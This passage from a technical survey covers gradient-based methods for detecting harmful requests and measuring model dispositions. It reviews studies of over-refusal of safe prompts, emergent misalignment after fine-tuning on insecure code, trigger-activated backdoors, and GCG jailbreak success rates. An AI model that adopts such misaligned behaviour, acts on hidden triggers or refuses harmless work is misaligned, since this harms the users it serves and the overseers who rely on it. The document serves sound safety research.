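The results also depend on the choice of unsafe reference prompts. When Xie and colleagues drew pairs of unsafe prompts at random from a pool of ten, the XSTest score averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. With five unsafe prompts, the average rose to 0.928 and the standard deviation halved. Changing the safe prompts made almost no difference. Two unsafe prompts can be enough, but the score then depends partly on which two the investigator picks.

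### A subspace of refusal gradients

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 20% of 225 safe XSTest prompts, whereas GradSafe wrongly flagged 13%. The comparison is loose because GradSafe's figure depends on its threshold, but it suggests that the gradients reflect more than the model's decision to refuse.

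To explain these mistaken refusals, Chen and colleagues looked for several directions that harmful prompts share, where GradSafe uses a single reference. They paired 200 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o, so the text was fixed and came from outside the model. They took the gradients with respect to LoRA adapters in the middle layers, stacked them as the rows of a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the gradients' total squared length they account for. The first ten directions, v₁ to v₁₀, define what the researchers call the refusal subspace. The part of a new gradient g that lies in it is

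Pg = (v₁ · g) v₁ + (v₂ · g) v₂ + … + (v₁₀ · g) v₁₀

Refusals resemble one another, so their gradients might share a few directions regardless of the prompts. Chen and colleagues tested this by shuffling the same 200 refusals among benign prompts. They also paired the benign prompts with helpful answers. For each group, they calculated what share of the gradients' total squared length its own ten leading directions captured, before and after subtracting the group's mean gradient. For 200 perpendicular gradients of equal length, the share would be 0.05.

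| Prompts and responses | Share in ten directions | Share after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Benign prompts, same refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Benign prompts, helpful answers | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The concentration rises from 0.29 to 0.78. Replacing helpful answers with refusals on benign prompts accounts for 0.28 of that rise, which is more than half. Subtracting the mean leaves a rise of 0.35, of which the refusals account for only 0.08. The rest appears when the prompts become harmful.

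The remaining difference may not be entirely due to harmfulness. Each harmful prompt had a refusal written for it, while the benign prompts were paired with refusals written for other requests. The harmful prompts may also be more alike in subject and phrasing than the benign ones. Shuffling the refusals among the harmful prompts would test the first explanation, and using benign prompts as uniform as the harmful ones would test the second.

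Chen and colleagues connect the subspace to mistaken refusals through the margin, here the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer to a harmless prompt. Let g_r and g_h be the loss gradients of these two responses, and let ḡ be the average gradient of harmful prompts with refusals. A training step of size η against ḡ lowers the loss of the refusal by about η g_r · ḡ and that of the helpful answer by about η g_h · ḡ. The margin therefore rises by about

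η (g_r − g_h) · ḡ

If ḡ is more similar to g_r than to g_h, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more inclined to refuse this harmless one. Across three models, the refusal subspace contained 82% to 89% of the squared length of ḡ. For 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts, the part of the product inside the subspace was positive and outweighed the part outside it, so the formula predicted that the model would become more inclined to refuse.

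When the researchers took such a step and measured the margins, the predicted and actual changes had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.37, so the gradients were only a weak guide to which prompts would change most. The formula should become accurate as steps get smaller, and these steps were small, so one would expect a closer match. Rounding errors could be one cause, since tiny changes in log-probability are easily lost at 16-bit precision.

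The subspace was still useful in training. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer harmless but alarming prompts, they removed the component Pg from the gradients of the helpful answers. Average compliance over five sets of such prompts was 87.4%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Removing only the mean harmful gradient gave 86.2%, which suggests that a single direction does not capture everything the subspace does. Their full method, which also trains the model to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, reached 90.9%.

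The full method's results stayed stable when the researchers varied the number of harmful prompts used to define the subspace. Replacing those prompts with ones from either of two other datasets changed compliance by less than two percentage points on every test. However, these are scores of the trained model, and different subspaces could lead to similar scores. Comparing the directions themselves would directly test whether the subspaces are similar. If V and V′ are matrices whose columns are the ten directions from two sources, ‖VᵀV′‖²F / 10 is 1 when the subspaces are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

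### GRADIEND: compressing a gradient to one number

GradSafe and the refusal subspace both use directions computed from reference prompts. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) presents software that trains a small network to find the direction. The software starts from sentences with one word hidden, such as "he", and an alternative, such as "she". With the text fixed, it computes the parameter gradient for each word.

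The network has an encoder, which turns a gradient g into a single number s, and a decoder, which turns s back into a vector as long as the gradient:

s = tanh(a · g + b)  and  d(s) = s u + c

Training adjusts the vectors a, u and c and the number b so that the decoder's output matches the gradient for the actual word minus the gradient for the alternative. This difference is the gradient of the margin between the alternative and the actual word, so it roughly reverses when the two words are swapped. A single number between −1 and 1 can therefore represent both directions.

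The software can also use the decoder to change the model. It adds a multiple of d(s) to the weights, and the sign of s determines which word becomes more likely. It tries several step sizes and normally keeps the largest one that leaves the model's general language ability almost intact.

Drechsel and Herbold tested whether the encoder learns more than particular words by training it on positive words such as "great" and negative words such as "bad", then testing it on other words. It separated the training words clearly and the new words less well. They also compared many features and found, for instance, that the gradients for "Muslim" leaned towards those for negative sentiment. They call these patterns hypotheses, as they had not run null controls, such as features with arbitrary word groups.

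### German articles

German articles make a harder test because the same word can serve several grammatical functions. *Der*, for example, marks masculine subjects and feminine nouns in the dative or genitive. Drechsel and colleagues used GRADIEND to test whether a model applies a grammatical rule or relies on memorized combinations of words and contexts. They studied six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters and trained a separate encoder for each change of gender or case, such as masculine to feminine for subjects.

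Because gradients for the correct article were often close to zero, the researchers gave the encoder the gradient for a wrong article instead. The decoder still had to produce the difference between the two gradients. When the gradient for the correct article is nearly zero, that difference is approximately the encoder's input with its sign reversed.

For sentences with any other combination of gender and case, the researchers used the correct article as both targets. The difference is then exactly zero, so the encoder should give a number near zero. The researchers labelled the two directions of the swap +1 and −1, and these neutral cases 0. The correlation between the encoder's numbers and the labels was at least 0.5 for every model and swap, and often above 0.9 for the German models that read context on both sides of a word.

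The neutral cases may have been easy to recognise because their gradients were small. Their input was the gradient for a correct article, which is often close to zero, so an encoder could map it to zero without representing anything about gender or case. The separation between +1 and −1 is more informative, since both groups consist of gradients for wrong articles.

An encoder trained on one grammatical setting often gave the same value to the same article swap in another. Weight changes learned for one setting also affected article choices in others, and the most affected neurons overlapped across settings. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models do not follow a strict rule and rely at least partly on memorised associations.

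Shared target words could account for some of this overlap. For a swap between *der* and *die*, the margin's error enters the lower layers as the difference between the same two rows of the output head, whatever the noun's gender or case. The gradients are therefore likely to be similar even in a model that uses gender and case correctly. Comparing them with gradients for swaps between two unrelated words in the same sentences would help show how much of the overlap comes from the words themselves.

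### The same text with and without a trait prompt

When two requests differ in subject, their gradients may differ for that reason alone. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, avoided this by scoring the same text with and without an addition that induces a trait. However, the main model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written that text under prompts that asked for evil answers. They measured activation gradients, not parameter gradients.

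The study compares two methods meant to stop a model from acquiring a trait present in its training data. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "Show malice in your answers" during training and leaves it out afterwards. Preventative steering adds a vector to the activations at one layer, also only during training. The researchers computed this vector by subtracting the model's average activation on neutral answers from its average activation on evil ones.

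Let v be this vector and h the activation at a token. The measure is the cosine similarity between v and −∂L/∂h, the direction in which moving h lowers the loss. A positive value means the training text pushes the activation further towards "evil", and a negative value means it pushes the activation away from it. The table gives the average cosine before training, the average loss per token, and a judge model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how evil the answers were after training.

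| Addition during training | Cosine with v | Loss per token | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0122 | 3.70 | 92 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.83 | about 87 |
| Evil prompts | 0.0023 | 3.36 | 32 |
| Evil vector | −0.0214 | 3.97 | 33 |

With the evil prompts, the model assigned the text a higher probability, and the push towards "evil" almost disappeared. With the vector, the push reversed. The cosines are tiny. Two random directions in a space with a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of 0.01 to 0.02, so the difference is visible only when averaged over many tokens.

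The reversal has a straightforward mathematical explanation. If the researchers add εv at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

where the sum covers all the tokens t. At a small ε, more of the vector lowers the loss, because the text is evil and the model did not expect it. Beyond the ε with the lowest loss, the vector supplies more than the text calls for, and the gradient points back. In the experiment, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75 and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The main experiments used ε = 2, well past this point.

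A random vector of the same length also produced a push back along its own direction, so such a push alone is not evidence of a trait. But the random vector did not reverse the push towards "evil". This control matters for any study that adds something to a model's state and then measures the gradient in the same direction.

Grant and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects what the model learns. During one epoch of training on evil text, they forced the gradient's component along v to point away from the trait at every layer. The evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 without the intervention. Forcing the component towards the trait while training on ordinary text raised the score from 0 to 97.7. In the evil-text runs, forcing the gradient's component along a random direction instead changed little. The effects are strong, but the intervention is crude. Forcing the component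 towards the trait on evil text reduced the judged coherence of the answers from 89.4 to 31.0.

Removing the component left the undefended model's score almost unchanged at 89.6. It did not make inoculation prompting less effective, and it only weakened preventative steering. The cosine with v therefore leaves out much of what the prompt does to training, even though reversing that component has a large effect.

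The pattern held across six traits in one model and for the evil trait in three others, where the vector always made the cosine negative. But the size of the shift was a poor predictor of how well each method worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompting reduced the evil score to 0.9 with a small shift, while steering left it at 55.8 with a much larger one.

These findings may not hold for parameter gradients, which are sums of the products δxᵀ over all positions. A prompt can change the errors δ, which activation gradients capture, but it also changes the incoming activations x and adds positions to the sum. A parameter gradient could therefore change considerably even if the push towards the trait stayed the same.

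### The request, the model or both

A GradSafe score depends on both the request and how a particular model responds to it. Xie and colleagues showed this by repeating the XSTest experiment with the pretrained version of Llama-2, which has not had the chat model's safety training. GradSafe's performance fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected by chance. The requests were the same, so their wording alone does not produce a useful signal. But the chat model had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations, so the drop cannot be attributed to safety training alone.

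The separation of harmful from benign requests is thus partly a fact about the model. An alarm on a single request is harder to interpret, because the request may be harmful or the model may be overcautious. To study the model, an investigator needs requests whose harmfulness is already known and at least two models to compare. If g(request, model) is the gradient of the same fixed response, the useful quantity is a difference of differences:

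[g(harmful, chat) − g(benign, chat)] − [g(harmful, base) − g(benign, base)]

The first bracket contains every difference between the requests in the chat model, including differences in topic and wording. Subtracting the second bracket removes the differences that already existed before the additional training. The subtraction is meaningful because the chat model started from the base model's weights.

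Investigators also need to vary the fixed response, because it can create a pattern of its own. In the study by Chen and colleagues, refusals made the gradients of benign prompts more alike, and the German article swaps gave similar gradients in different grammatical settings. They could repeat the calculation with a refusal, a helpful answer and an unrelated sentence. A result that appears with only one of these responses may reflect that text rather than how the model treats harmful requests.

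## Reading what training does to a model

If the probes stay the same and the weights change, any difference between two gradients of a fixed response comes from training. An investigator can also use the gradient computed before training to predict how a dataset would change the response's probability. Both uses rely on the same approximation.

### The first-order rule

Let g(probe) be the gradient of the probe's loss and g(train) the gradient of the loss on some training data, both at the current weights θ. A plain training step of size η moves the weights to θ − η g(train). Expanding the probe's loss L around θ gives

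L(θ − η g(train)) = L(θ) − η g(probe) · g(train) + terms in η² and higher powers

For a small enough step the higher terms hardly matter, so the change in the probe's loss is approximately

−η g(probe) · g(train) = −η × ‖g(probe)‖ × ‖g(train)‖ × cosine

Suppose the two norms are 2 and 5, the cosine is 0.02 and the step size is 0.01. The loss changes by −0.01 × 2 × 5 × 0.02 = −0.002, which would raise a response's probability from 10% to 10.02%. If 500 steps in a row had the same effect, the loss would fall by 1 and the response would become 2.7 times as likely. With a negative cosine, training would make the response less likely.

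The approximation can fail even for a step that looks small. The η² term is ½ η² g(train)ᵀ H g(train), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the probe's loss. In the example, a curvature of 1.6 along the step would make this term 0.002 and cancel the predicted change. Small cosines make the problem worse because they shrink the first-order term but not the η² term.

*RAFP* (2025) applies the same rule to tracing which model another model descends from. It argues that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the probability of odd responses to rare prompts, because few training examples have gradients that align with the gradients of those responses. This stability helps when tracing a model's origin, but it makes very unusual text a poor probe for detecting the effects of training.

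### Emergent misalignment

Most of the relevant gradient studies concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When asked about other things, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Their answers were misaligned in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

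When the prompts requested the same flawed code for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. This educational version is a useful control for gradient studies because the two datasets differ only in their prompts.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for the effect. In the first, harmful examples are evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating, and the model uses its revised picture of that author everywhere. In the second, the weights that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour, so the damage is a by-product. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) defends a third explanation, that the new training erodes earlier safety training and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return.

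*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and models usually mastered the training task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

### Nadaf's first-step reading

Nadaf studied one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. His probes were 195 pairs of replies to prompts unrelated to the training data, grouped into 75 prompt clusters. Each pair contained a misaligned and an aligned reply of similar length, as labelled by a judge model. The same three published misaligned versions of the model wrote both kinds of reply, which keeps differences in writing style out of the comparison. The text stayed fixed during the measurements, but it came from models closely related to the one being tested.

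For each pair, Nadaf measured the margin M in favour of the misaligned reply, summed over tokens. In the original model, M averaged −79 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), so the model gave the aligned replies much higher probability overall. He then computed the parameter gradient ∇M and compared it with the first step that training on a given dataset would take.

Adam begins by moving every weight by nearly the same amount, so the direction of this step is just the sign of each gradient entry, reversed:

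u = −sign(g(train))  and  first-step reading = ∇M · u

For example, if ∇M = (2, −1) and g(train) = (−3, 0.5), then u = (1, −1) and the reading is 3. A positive reading means the first step would raise the margin and favour the misaligned reply. Using signs also keeps a dataset from getting a larger reading only because the model assigns it low probability.

Nadaf computed the reading for insecure code and for its educational counterpart, using 64 examples for each gradient. Insecure code had the higher reading in 69% of the 75 clusters. A permutation test, which randomly reversed the sign of each cluster's difference, gave a p-value of 0.0001, the smallest the test could produce.

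The difference is consistent but small. A randomly chosen insecure reading was higher than a randomly chosen educational one only about 54% of the time (Cliff's delta = 0.075). Readings varied widely between clusters, but each cluster's readings were almost the same for both datasets (correlation = 0.99), so the effect would have been very hard to see without the paired design.

In another paired comparison, Nadaf added text to the training prompts to make the bad behaviour unsurprising, similar to the inoculation prompts that Grant and colleagues studied. This lowered the first-step reading by slightly more than the difference between insecure and educational code. Scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. He did not check whether the added text also prevented misalignment after full training.

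### Why the cosines alone say little

Nadaf also calculated the average cosine between the margin's gradient and several directions. A positive value again means a push towards the misaligned replies.

| Direction | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0316 |
| First step on benign chat | 0.0233 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0192 |
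| Random signs | 0.0000029 |

The cosines for all three text-based directions are thousands of times larger than the one for the random direction. With about ten billion weights, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of around 0.00001, so 0.02 is large. But harmless chat pushes towards misalignment more than insecure code does, and mismatched prompts and answers push harder still. Comparing insecure code only with random directions would have suggested an overwhelming link to misalignment.

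Nadaf does not know what causes this shared push. Any training on new text might make the model less likely to give the aligned replies, which resemble its usual style. But in the one experiment where he tracked the two halves of the margin separately, fine-tuning made those replies more likely, which counts against this explanation.

The meaningful number is the difference between insecure and educational code, 0.0014. Compressing the gradients could easily obscure it, since projecting them to 8,192 numbers adds noise about eight times as large. Nadaf therefore computed the inner products on the full gradients, with 32-bit arithmetic and 64-bit sums.

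Another of his experiments limits what one can infer from the direction of a parameter gradient. He had the original model read the same replies after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. He derived a small set of "persona" directions from the differences in its activations. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

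When he instead removed the persona directions from the weight gradient, the rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they are not perfectly comparable. Still, a direction can be decisive in the activations without having any visible importance in the parameter gradients. Removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than misalignment.

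### What the forecast predicts

To test whether the first step predicts the effects of later training, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on each dataset with three random seeds and measured the margins again at six checkpoints, from step 20 to step 375. Across the 75 clusters, the first-step reading correlated with the actual change in the margin at 0.77 to 0.80. The correlation was as strong at step 20 as at step 375, so the pattern of margin changes was present almost from the start.

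Most of this pattern is not specific to insecure code. The reading from one dataset predicted the margin changes from the other nearly as well as those from its own dataset. After 375 steps, the average margin had risen by 39.5 nats with insecure code and by 35.0 nats, about 89% as much, with the educational code used as a control.

The forecast mainly identifies probes that fine-tuning moves easily. The first-step readings varied mostly because the cosines varied. The standard deviation of the cosines was 90% of their mean, compared with 26% for the norms of the margin's gradients. Some probes apparently have gradients that align well with a direction common to both datasets.

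*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that a model's activations on the evaluation prompts, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, predicted its alignment scores on those prompts afterwards. Some questions seem to be more vulnerable than others before anyone has chosen the harmful data. A more specific test of Nadaf's forecast would check whether the difference between the two datasets' readings predicts the difference between their effects on the margin.

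### Why judged replies did not show the contrast

The difference between insecure and educational code did not appear in the models' own replies. Nadaf sampled 400 replies per model to the eight questions from the original experiment, and a judge rated them. The untrained model gave no misaligned replies. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned replies 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of the expected order.

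The test may have been too coarse. At a rate of 5%, 400 independent replies have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and replies to the same question are not independent. The judge also used only about ten different scores. A cut-off at 30 points determined which replies counted as misaligned, so the rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. The test would miss a shift in probability that left most replies on the same side of the cut-off.

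Alternatively, the educational framing may not protect this model, in which case the gradients reflected a real difference between the datasets that did not affect behaviour. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the margin and the judged rate disagree and neither is an independent standard.

Judging a model's answers can miss something it has learned. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice with varying shares of harmful examples. The model's activations shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, but its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the answers of the same fine-tuned models also worsened steadily. Nadaf's model does not reason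 before answering, so the same mechanism cannot explain his result, but Kaplan's finding is a good reason to test models in more than one setting before trusting a low rate.

### Two framings of the same code

Giordani compared the gradients of insecure and educational examples without a separate probe. The code was identical in both datasets. He took 400 examples from each and computed the gradient of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's loss with respect to the 26 million weights in the last attention layer's output matrix. He then subtracted the mean gradient from each gradient and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of examples.

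Gradients were often similar within a dataset and often perpendicular or opposite between datasets. Giordani concludes that the model responds to the intent behind a request, and that training on the two datasets could push it in opposing directions.

Centring makes the second conclusion much less secure. It makes the averages of two equally large groups point in exactly opposite directions, however similar they were before, just as it does with two single gradients. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Nadaf's results suggest that the actual gradients may also have been similar before centring, since both versions of the code moved his margins in the same direction by nearly the same amount. But he used a different model and measure, so the uncentred cosines from Giordani's experiment would be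 a better check.

The clusters show that the gradients differ systematically between the datasets. The difference could come from intent or from wording, because the educational prompts share phrases that the insecure ones lack, such as a note that the flaws are intentional. Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the datasets could be responsible. Testing educational prompts with varied phrasing, and harmless prompts with an equally long but irrelevant note, would help separate the effects of intent and wording.

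Giordani also plotted the gradient similarities for the pretrained base model but did not discuss them. They matter for his hypothesis that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. If the datasets separate just as clearly in the base model, the instruct model's later training cannot have produced the separation. If they separate less clearly, safety training could explain the difference, but so could anything else the instruct model learned after pretraining.

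### Tracing misaligned replies back to insecure code

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion, both already made misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code. They asked whether the gradients of the models' harmful replies resembled those of the code.

1. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the replies that another language model judged clearly misaligned. These were the targets.
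2. They computed parameter gradients in the last four blocks of the network for the targets, for 6,000 examples of insecure code and for 6,000 similar examples of secure code.
3. They compressed the gradients and scored each piece of code by its average similarity to the targets.

The scores separated insecure from secure code with an AUROC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. They repeated the test with the models as they were before the insecure-code training, and with each model computing gradients for the other's misaligned replies:

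| Model computing the gradients | Replies from its own family | Replies from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after insecure-code training | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, after insecure-code training | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, before | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Mistral, before | 0.431 | 0.502 |

The Mistral model worked almost as well with Qwen's replies as with its own. But the Qwen model scored 0.247 with Mistral's replies, which is worse than chance, because it ranked secure code above insecure code about three times out of four. Misaligned replies from one model therefore may not work as a probe for another.

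The targets in the main test were the models' own outputs, and this changes what their gradients mean. Own-output gradients average to zero over all of a model's samples, but usually not over the misaligned ones alone. For a single prompt, let r be the total probability of all misaligned replies. Then

∇r = Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = r × (average of ∇log p(y) over misaligned samples)

where the sum covers the misaligned replies. Dividing by r shows that the average equals ∇log r, the direction that most increases the rate of misaligned replies. The targets therefore have a natural interpretation for the model that wrote them, provided that sampling follows the model's full distribution and the loss is summed over tokens. For a different model, the same replies are fixed text, and their gradients partly reflect an unfamiliar style. This may be one reason why the replies did not transfer reliably.

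Another concern is that the misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Giordani found that fine-tuning the same Qwen model raised the average log-probability of the insecure code from −105 to −18. This difference in familiarity alone could make the gradients differ. The low scores before training are as consistent with this explanation as with Reddy and colleagues' conclusion that the link appears only once a model is misaligned. A fairer test would use insecure code that the models had never seen.

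Reddy and colleagues had more practical success with fixed targets. They took 43,469 unsafe responses from an existing dataset and computed gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. From the 939,343 training examples in Tulu 3, they then removed the 20% most similar to the unsafe responses and fine-tuned three other models on the rest. The table shows how often GCG, a jailbreak method that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request, succeeded against these models.

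| Model | All data | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

This is stronger evidence than an AUROC because the researchers changed the training data and measured the resulting models. The gradients also transferred from one model to three others, unlike those for emergent misalignment. A link between unsafe responses and data that weakens safety in general may transfer more easily than a link between code and unrelated harmful opinions. But an example can resemble an unsafe response without being harmful. When the researchers removed 40% of the data, the success rate for Llama rose back to 39%.

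### Comparing a gradient with a difference in weights

Contributors to an online research forum have discussed comparing a single gradient with the difference between two models' weights. For example, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on sycophantic answers and another on frank ones, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. The subtraction removes much of what both copies learned, such as the format of the answers. Training on an example whose negative gradient aligns with this difference should make the model more sycophantic.

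A single gradient takes far less compute than another round of fine-tuning, but it is noisier. It reflects one text and one set of weights, whereas a weight difference accumulates hundreds of steps over many examples. Repeated small steps can also lead to weights that one large step would not reach, even on the same data.

With a fixed response, the relationship can be made more precise. Let Δ be the difference between the weights after and before training. The inner product ∇M · Δ, using the gradient before training, is the first-order prediction of how much the margin changed. Because the gradient changes along the way, a better estimate averages the gradients at the two ends:

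change in M ≈ ½ (∇M before + ∇M after) · Δ

For example, the function θ²/2 of a single weight θ has gradient θ. If the weight moves from 2 to 0, the function falls from 2 to 0. The initial gradient predicts a change of 2 × (−2) = −4, which is twice the true change. The average of the initial and final gradients is 1, which gives the correct change of −2. Averaging the two gradients gives the exact change for any quadratic function, but a long training run may need intermediate checkpoints.

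Two forward passes, like those Haseeb and Tahir used, would give the change in the margin directly. The gradient is useful because the inner product is a sum over all the weights, so the investigator can split it by layer. For example, if the middle layers contributed 0.9 to the change in a margin and the late layers contributed −0.4, the forward passes would show only the total rise of 0.5.

Nadaf's study comes closest to testing this proposal. He compared the original model's margin gradients with the full weight changes of the three published misaligned models. The average cosines were between 0.0028 and 0.0037, far above the random level but only a fifth to a seventh of the cosine for the first step on insecure code. The first step on benign chat also had a much higher cosine than any of these weight changes. A detector that used a simple threshold would have rated one step on benign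 chat as a greater risk than the training that produced the misaligned models.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a single step changes a model very differently from a finished training run. The right control would be the weight change from an equally long fine-tuning run on harmless data. The low cosines show that the original gradient poorly predicts where a long run ends up, but they do not mean that the training had little effect on the margins.

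### Following a canonical response through training

An investigator with access to training checkpoints could recompute the gradients of a few canonical responses at each checkpoint. This might show when a disposition starts to form. The timing matters because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that the unwanted behaviour usually appeared late enough for early stopping to prevent it.

Related studies have measured other quantities. Li and colleagues tracked gradients during fine-tuning, but they computed them on training examples to explain an accuracy gap. Nadaf measured his margins at six checkpoints and compared them with a gradient from the original model. He notes that what happens between the first step and the finished model remains unmeasured.

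In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used activations to track two behaviours, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing with users' stated beliefs. For each behaviour, they found a small set of directions that captured how the activations varied when the model showed it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed these directions substantially. Training with rewards mostly preserved them and changed how often or how strongly the model used them.

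An investigator could use canonical responses to test whether parameter gradients follow the same pattern. If they do, supervised fine-tuning should rotate the gradient of a stock agreement more than reward training does when both change the margin by the same amount. The changes must match because a run that alters behaviour more will probably rotate the gradient more, whichever training method it uses. The investigator should also use the margin's gradient, to avoid fading, and include a run on harmless data to measure how much rotation any training would cause.

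## Testing whether the reading measures a disposition

Suppose an investigator takes a model's gradients on the agreement probes and computes their average cosine with a reference gradient from a sycophantic model. This average is a reading, a number calculated from fixed-probe gradients. Model A may have a higher reading than model B because A is more inclined to agree with false claims, or only because A is more enthusiastic, comes from a different model family, or has weights on a different scale.

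To rule out such explanations, the investigator can check whether the reading:

1. stays stable when the wording of the responses changes;
2. rises with a trait that someone has trained into models to known degrees;
3. stays low for models trained to have other traits;
4. predicts what models write in reply to new prompts;
5. leads to a change in the training or the weights that alters the behaviour.

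GradSafe, GRIFT and Nadaf's first-step reading each faced some of these tests, but none of them faced all five.

### Repeatability across wordings

An agreement reading should rank models in nearly the same order whether the response is "That is true." or "Indeed, that statement is right." To check this, the investigator calculates the reading separately for each wording and correlates the results across models. If the average correlation between two wordings is r, an average over k wordings has a reliability of

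k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The reliability of a reading averaged over k wordings is its expected correlation with the average over another k wordings of the same kind. If readings from two single wordings correlate at r = 0.5, averaging over three wordings gives a reliability of 0.75, and averaging over ten gives 0.91. With r = 0.1, three wordings give only 0.25, so most of the variation in the reading would come from the particular sentences chosen.

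The reading does not measure a disposition if the models' ranking changes whenever the probe's wording changes. It also fails if an unrelated sentence produces the same ranking as the agreement. This could easily happen, since Zhang and colleagues found that an arbitrary string produced a gradient almost as large as a stock refusal did.

Differences in the reading between prompts are harder to judge. A model might defer to users about medicine but not about geography, and a good reading should then differ between the two subjects.

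### Known degrees of a trait

For the next test, the investigator fine-tunes copies of one base model on data in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers are sycophantic, keeping the prompts and the number of training steps the same. The reading, taken on claims that were absent from training, should rise with the share of sycophantic answers. Five models would fall into the right order by luck once in 120 tries. Repeating the series with other random seeds shows how much the readings vary by chance.

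The share of sycophantic data only roughly indicates how strong the trait is. In Kaplan's experiment, for example, a model's answers did not look worse until 90% of its training data was harmful. The investigator should therefore also measure how often each copy agrees with false claims in its own replies.

If the reading separates the base model from all the copies, but not the copies from one another, it detects fine-tuning in general. The reading might also follow the amount of training. Doubling the number of training steps on honest answers would expose this, because the reading would rise when it should stay low.

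Copies trained on a single trait may also be too easy to recognise. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that such training leaves strong traces of its subject in a model's activations, even when the model processes unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. A reading that works only on narrowly trained copies may therefore miss a model that became sycophantic during broad training, so some copies should learn the trait from a small part of a varied dataset.

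### Specificity against other traits

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show why control models are important. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to have various backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each of five backdoors, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They then compared the models' weights, activations and outputs with the original's, and ranked 72,558 vocabulary items by how strongly each comparison pointed to them.

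For four of the backdoors, no method ranked words describing the hidden behaviour highly when applied to the control. The exception was a backdoor whose trigger switched off refusals, making the model comply with harmful requests. For this backdoor, the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "unethical". Their best method ranked a refusal word first in the version trained with LoRA adapters, but it ranked these words just as high in the control, which had also been trained on refusals. So the method had detected that training affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

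A control for the agreement reading would train a copy of the model on the same false claims, with honest corrections as the answers. Other controls could train copies to be enthusiastic, brief or overcautious. A copy trained on harmless chat is also necessary, because one step of training on harmless chat moved Nadaf's margins further towards misalignment than insecure code did. If any of these copies gets a reading close to that of the sycophantic copies, the reading is not specific to agreement.

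### Free behaviour on new prompts

The investigator now samples replies to new prompts and counts how often each model agrees with a false claim. Forced text cannot replace this step. For instance, Haseeb and Tahir's margins barely differed between the finance model and two others that gave fewer misaligned answers.

The sample size for this test is the number of models. With 12 independently trained models, a correlation between reading and behaviour has to exceed about 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Sampling more replies from each model makes its measured rate of the behaviour more precise but doesn't increase the sample size.

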